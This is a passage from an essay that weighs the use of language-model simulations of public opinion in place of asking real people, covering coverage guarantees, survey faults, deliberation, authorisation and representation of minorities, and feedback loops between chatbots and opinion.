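Past errors are more useful when they are consistent. Tan and Zrnic also studied a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer on Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. To estimate how often each of 73 chatbots would win, they used the reward model's past errors on the other chatbots. Their intervals for the win rates had a median width of 6.7 points and contained the real win rate for all 73 chatbots, while intervals based on the predictions alone contained it for only 19% of the chatbots.

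The method replaces random sampling of people with an assumption about questions, called task exchangeability. The new question must be like a random draw from the same pool as the past ones, with no reason to expect in advance that it will be harder to predict. This is plausible when a survey repeats its questions every four years, or when one more chatbot is added to a list of similar ones. It is hard to defend when the new question is about how chatbots portray surgeons and the past cases are ratings of political parties. The past cases should also concern groups like the minority, but few surveys include enough members of such groups to provide those cases.

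Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over questions. Hou and Wang give an example in which intervals contain the truth 99% of the time for nine tenths of the questions and 59% of the time for the rest. Average coverage is 95%, but a developer whose question is in the last tenth faces a 41% chance that the interval misses the truth. Coverage could vary across groups in the same way if the past cases mostly concern people whom language models simulate well. Hou and Wang reviewed 27 studies that compared simulated answers with real ones, and only two tested whether uncertainty intervals contained the truth. They found no evidence from multiple surveys on how often such intervals contain the truth for small groups.

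## What asking people supplies besides an estimate

The last premise of the argument for substitution is that asking people provides nothing of value besides an estimate. A fair test compares modelling with real surveys, in which many answers are poor.

### Faults in asked answers

The order in which a survey lists two answers can change the result. In November 2024, Pew Research Center asked 11,114 Americans in an online opt-in survey whether undocumented immigrants should be able to stay in the country legally. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 43% said no when that answer came first, but only 34% when it came second. Each version went to a random half of the sample, so real opinion was about the same in both halves. Under a rule with a 40% threshold, the order of the answers would have decided the outcome.

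People also answer questions they have hardly thought about. In the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, about 65% took the same side both times, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. One explanation is that about 30% had a fixed opinion and the other 70% answered at random, since half of that 70% would have repeated their answer by chance, bringing the total to 65%. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, examined the same interviews and rejected this conclusion, partly because a person can have a real attitude and still express it differently from one year to the next.

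If many people do answer at random, they pull the result towards 50%. Suppose 30% of a group have an opinion, only a fifth of those support a proposal, and everyone else answers at random. The survey then shows 41% support, and the group can't use the 40% veto. A model that predicted the group's survey answers perfectly would have the same error.

Bogus respondents, who click through surveys to collect the reward, distort estimates for small groups more than for large ones. In Mercer's survey, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of four such trap questions. Removing that 18% roughly halved the effect of answer order on the immigration question. Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers are looking for such people. Suppose the developer uses an opt-in survey, and 1% of the other respondents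 falsely claim to belong to the minority, adding ten people to the twelve real members. If 30% of the real members support a proposal and all ten false members say yes, the direct estimate is about 62%.

Cleaning the data doesn't always help. When Mercer kept only respondents whose name and address matched a voter register, the effect of answer order grew from 9 points to 14, because the matching removed many honest people who had preferred not to identify themselves. Polls that recruit a random sample by post mostly avoid the problem, since people can't sign themselves up. Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five fake accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, but only about $22 from its own panel.

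Some responses to online surveys may not come from people. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) devised checks that only 2.4% of people failed when taking the survey in person. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. By contrast, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found probable machine-written text in fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't test its detection tool.

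Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get a chatbot's help with an answer from software that completes surveys by itself. They argue that nobody has shown such software to be common on well-run platforms, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Help from chatbots may be much more common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, although this doesn't prove they used a chatbot. A developer who relies on a badly checked survey may therefore be using simulated respondents without realising it, and would not know whom they simulate.

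Since a good model can beat a bad survey on accuracy, the case for asking has to rest partly on something else.

### Opinions that form in answering

Few people have a settled view on how a chatbot should portray surgeons and judges, so a model that accurately predicts their first reaction may only be predicting a guess. Deliberative polls try to find out what people would think after considering a question properly. Revel and Pénigaud explain that organisers survey a representative group, give its members information and time to argue with one another, and then survey them again. The answers can change, so a developer has to decide whether a model should predict the earlier or the later ones. Predicting the later answers requires examples from people who have deliberated, and none exist for a new question.

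Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, proposes to model informed opinion. Everyone would still vote, but would also take a short test of political knowledge. A regression would estimate how votes vary with test scores among people who share characteristics such as age, income, religion and party. The analyst would then set everybody's score to the maximum and add up the predicted votes. Applied to 2,194 people in a British survey, the method raises support for remaining in the European Union from 49.4% to 54.5%. Ahlstrom-Vij cites earlier American work by Scott Althaus, where the same kind of adjustment moved collective opinion by 6.5 points on average.

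These figures suggest that the gap between casual and informed opinion is as large as many of the modelling errors in earlier sections. They are weaker evidence of what any particular person would think if informed. People who follow politics may also differ from others in temperament or the sources they trust, and the regression would count the effects of those differences as effects of knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij objects to deliberative polls on the different ground that a few days of discussion can't make people well informed.

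Asking can also turn up an answer that nobody had thought to model. A member of the minority might say that the chatbot should ask users which portrayal they want, or that the question misses what bothers people about these stories. Someone else might say they have no opinion, and the Baltimore study suggests that simulated respondents say this too rarely. A survey with two boxes to tick can't record any of these answers, so this advantage comes from open questions and discussion. But Revel and Pénigaud report that only about 8% to 13% of people accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly, and that assemblies tend to work on questions their sponsors have already framed.

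### A predictor that is always right

Could a country drop an election if a predictor had been right about every voter in every election for fifty years? In this hypothetical, the predictor finishes the day before the polls open, and officials keep its results sealed until they have counted the votes. In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise", which Revel and Pénigaud discuss, a computer interviews one voter and then decides who should govern. *do we want to be able to predict an election result*, a blog post prompted by the forecaster Nate Silver's success, considers the same possibility and sees a possible benefit in it, since software that covered the whole population might include people whom polling stations exclude.

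Replacing elections with a predictor raises practical objections. Nobody could check that the predictor was still right, though the country could hold occasional real elections at random times. Without campaigns, people would not learn what campaigns teach them, so the predictor would have to work out how they would have voted after a campaign that never took place. It would also have to know how each person votes, which the secret ballot prevents. But suppose that engineers solve all of these problems.

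A vote does more than reveal a preference. If an estate agent correctly predicts that you would accept an offer for your house, your signature adds no information, but the buyer has no right to the house until you sign. A vote similarly helps give a government its authority. Revel and Pénigaud add that everyone can see that voting treats people as equals, since each person gets one vote, whereas few could verify that a complicated model had given everyone the same weight. They also stress that a government's authority is conditional, because voters can take it away.

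When a patient is unconscious, doctors act on a prediction of what the patient would have consented to. They do so because they can't ask, and a patient who wakes up can refuse further treatment. By analogy, substituting a prediction for an answer is easier to justify when asking is impossible than when it is merely expensive.

The country could vote to adopt the predictor, since people can authorise a model to represent them. Participants in the food charity's system did something close to this when they chose their model. But people would also need a way to change their minds, so at least the vote on whether to keep the predictor would have to be a real one. If the predictor forecast that vote too, and the country accepted the forecast, nobody could withdraw the consent on which the arrangement rests.

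Choosing a chatbot's default matters less than choosing a government, and a company doesn't need anyone's permission for most design choices. But the more a developer claims to speak for other people, the more it needs their authorisation. It can say "we chose this default" without claiming anyone else's authority, but if it says "the minority supports this default" without having asked them, it is using their authority without permission.

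### Speaking for other people

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 papers and products that proposed replacing human participants with AI, usually to save time and money, diversify the data or protect people from harm. Agnew and colleagues concede that better models may fix inaccuracies in the simulated responses. Their main objection is that participation should give people some power over the result. Real participants can withhold data, drop out, complain or report misconduct, which simulated ones don't do. They find it especially perverse to simulate marginalised groups as a remedy for having excluded them.

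Most surveys would fail this test too. In OpenAI's exercise, for example, the company decided which changes to make. Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise participation that gives people no influence. Still, even ordinary respondents have some power because they can refuse to answer, whereas a developer who simulates a group never learns that its members would rather not. About half of the people in Mercer's survey refused to give their name and address, and they were more careful respondents than those who agreed.

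*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) links the moral objection with a measurable error. The researchers collected answers from 3,200 people, some writing as members of a group and others imitating a group they did not belong to, and checked which set the answers of four language models resembled more. When the question was about life as a member of the group, the models' portrayals of people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. When one model was asked about immigration while portraying a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see the border.

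Wang and colleagues attribute this misportrayal to how the models were trained. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and when a text does name an identity, the author may well be an outsider writing about the group. Training also rewards the most likely wording, which flattens differences within a group. They tested models from 2023 and make no claim about systems trained in other ways. They found no such misportrayal when the models judged whether a phrase was offensive. They also accept that simulation can be reasonable for pilot studies, or where the questions would distress people.

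If a future model removed the error, part of the objection would no longer apply. The rest is based on the history that Wang and colleagues describe, in which others have spoken for disabled people and got their priorities wrong. Relatives and carers of autistic people, for example, have pressed for medical treatment when many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. The relatives and carers probably thought their predictions were accurate, and autistic people could correct them only by speaking for themselves.

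### When predictions change opinion

When a developer uses predicted opinions to shape a chatbot, the chatbot can change the opinions being predicted. Suppose 45% of a group support the more equal portrayal, but a model estimates 55% and the developer adopts that estimate. If using the chatbot closes a tenth of the remaining gap between real and predicted support each year, a majority will support the portrayal in the seventh year. The model's error will have halved by then because opinion moved towards the estimate.

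Tomašev and colleagues study a more general version, in which the AI assistants described earlier also pull users towards the picture they have learned. They assume that changing conditions call for changing values, and that people adapt with a delay. When conditions change at a steady rate, the user's values lag behind them by

(*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*) steps

where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast the user adapts. The table uses their default value of 0.05 for *w*.

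| Assistant's pull (*α*) | Updating speed (*λ*) | User behind conditions | Assistant's picture behind user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 36 steps | 2 steps |

The gap between the assistant's picture and the user is the same in the first three rows, although the user falls five times as far behind. A developer who checked predictions against people's current answers would therefore not notice the delay. Asking more often corresponds to a higher *λ*, which removes most but not all of the delay in the last row. These results come from a simple mathematical model, and nobody has measured how strong the pull is in practice. The direction of the pull is plausible, since Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with an AI changed people's beliefs for at least two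 months.

Politics has a similar loop. In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries that leaders will learn from AI what the public thinks and then repeat it to the public, whose sense of reality would then rest on something artificial. People can interrupt the loop by answering for themselves, but only if someone asks them before the default has been in place for years.

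### People who never answer

One strong reply from defenders of modelling is that no survey asks everyone. A sample of 1,000 leaves out more than 99.999% of American adults, none of whom authorised the thousand to speak for them. If leaving them out is acceptable, it is hard to see why using a model's estimate would not be.

Under random sampling, even the people left out had a chance of being chosen, and those who were chosen share their situation and may raise objections that others in the group would raise. A model fitted mostly to other people's answers gives them neither that chance nor someone in their situation who can object. The difference is one of degree, and it shrinks when only 3% of the people invited take part.

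The other reply is that modelling may be the only way to count people who never respond. Leaving them out also requires an assumption about their views. If 3% of people answer and 55% of those support a proposal, reporting 55% assumes that the other 97% would split the same way. An explicit model at least lets critics see the assumption and replace it with a better one.

*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI personas that estimate how abstainers would have voted in national elections and in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Errors in the estimates did less damage under what the study calls fair voting methods than under ordinary majority rule. This addresses the concern about accuracy, but not the differences in why people abstain. Some can't get to a polling station, while others reject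 the choice on offer. Casting a predicted vote for someone in the second group overrides their decision not to vote.

### Evidence or votes

Much of the disagreement depends on what the developer does with the estimate. The developer can treat it as evidence, which people weigh and may set aside, or as a vote, which the aggregation rule counts automatically. In virtual democracy, the predictions are votes. Revel and Pénigaud, who oppose binding uses, compare AI-generated pictures of public opinion to a compass. Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher whom Karpas also interviewed, similarly advises political parties that they may test a message on simulated voters when the stakes are low and the decision is reversible, but shouldn't use simulated voters to decide whether to enter an alliance.

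Researchers who use simulations to help choose survey questions, as Bafna and colleagues recommend, are treating the simulations as evidence. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish such exploratory uses from treating simulated and real people as interchangeable. They cite a comparison with 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A researcher who then tests people will discover these false positives.

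Estimates can do harm even when used as evidence. The legal scholars Elmendorf and Wood expect that politicians who know more about voters' preferences would represent their constituents more faithfully and discriminate less by race. But they warn that, over time, the same knowledge could help parties draw more unfair electoral districts and provide services less equally. A developer who knows what each group will tolerate could likewise use that knowledge to avoid complaints instead of serving people better.

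Under the veto rule, if a model estimates the minority's support at 38%, the developer can delay the default and ask more of its members, so a wrong estimate wastes some time and money. If the model estimates 55%, the developer has reason to expect agreement but has not obtained it. Treating that estimate as a vote would deny the minority its veto without telling any of its members. The same happens if the developer calls the estimate "advice" but always follows it. Members of the minority need to be able to see the figure published in their name, dispute it, and have their own answers replace it.
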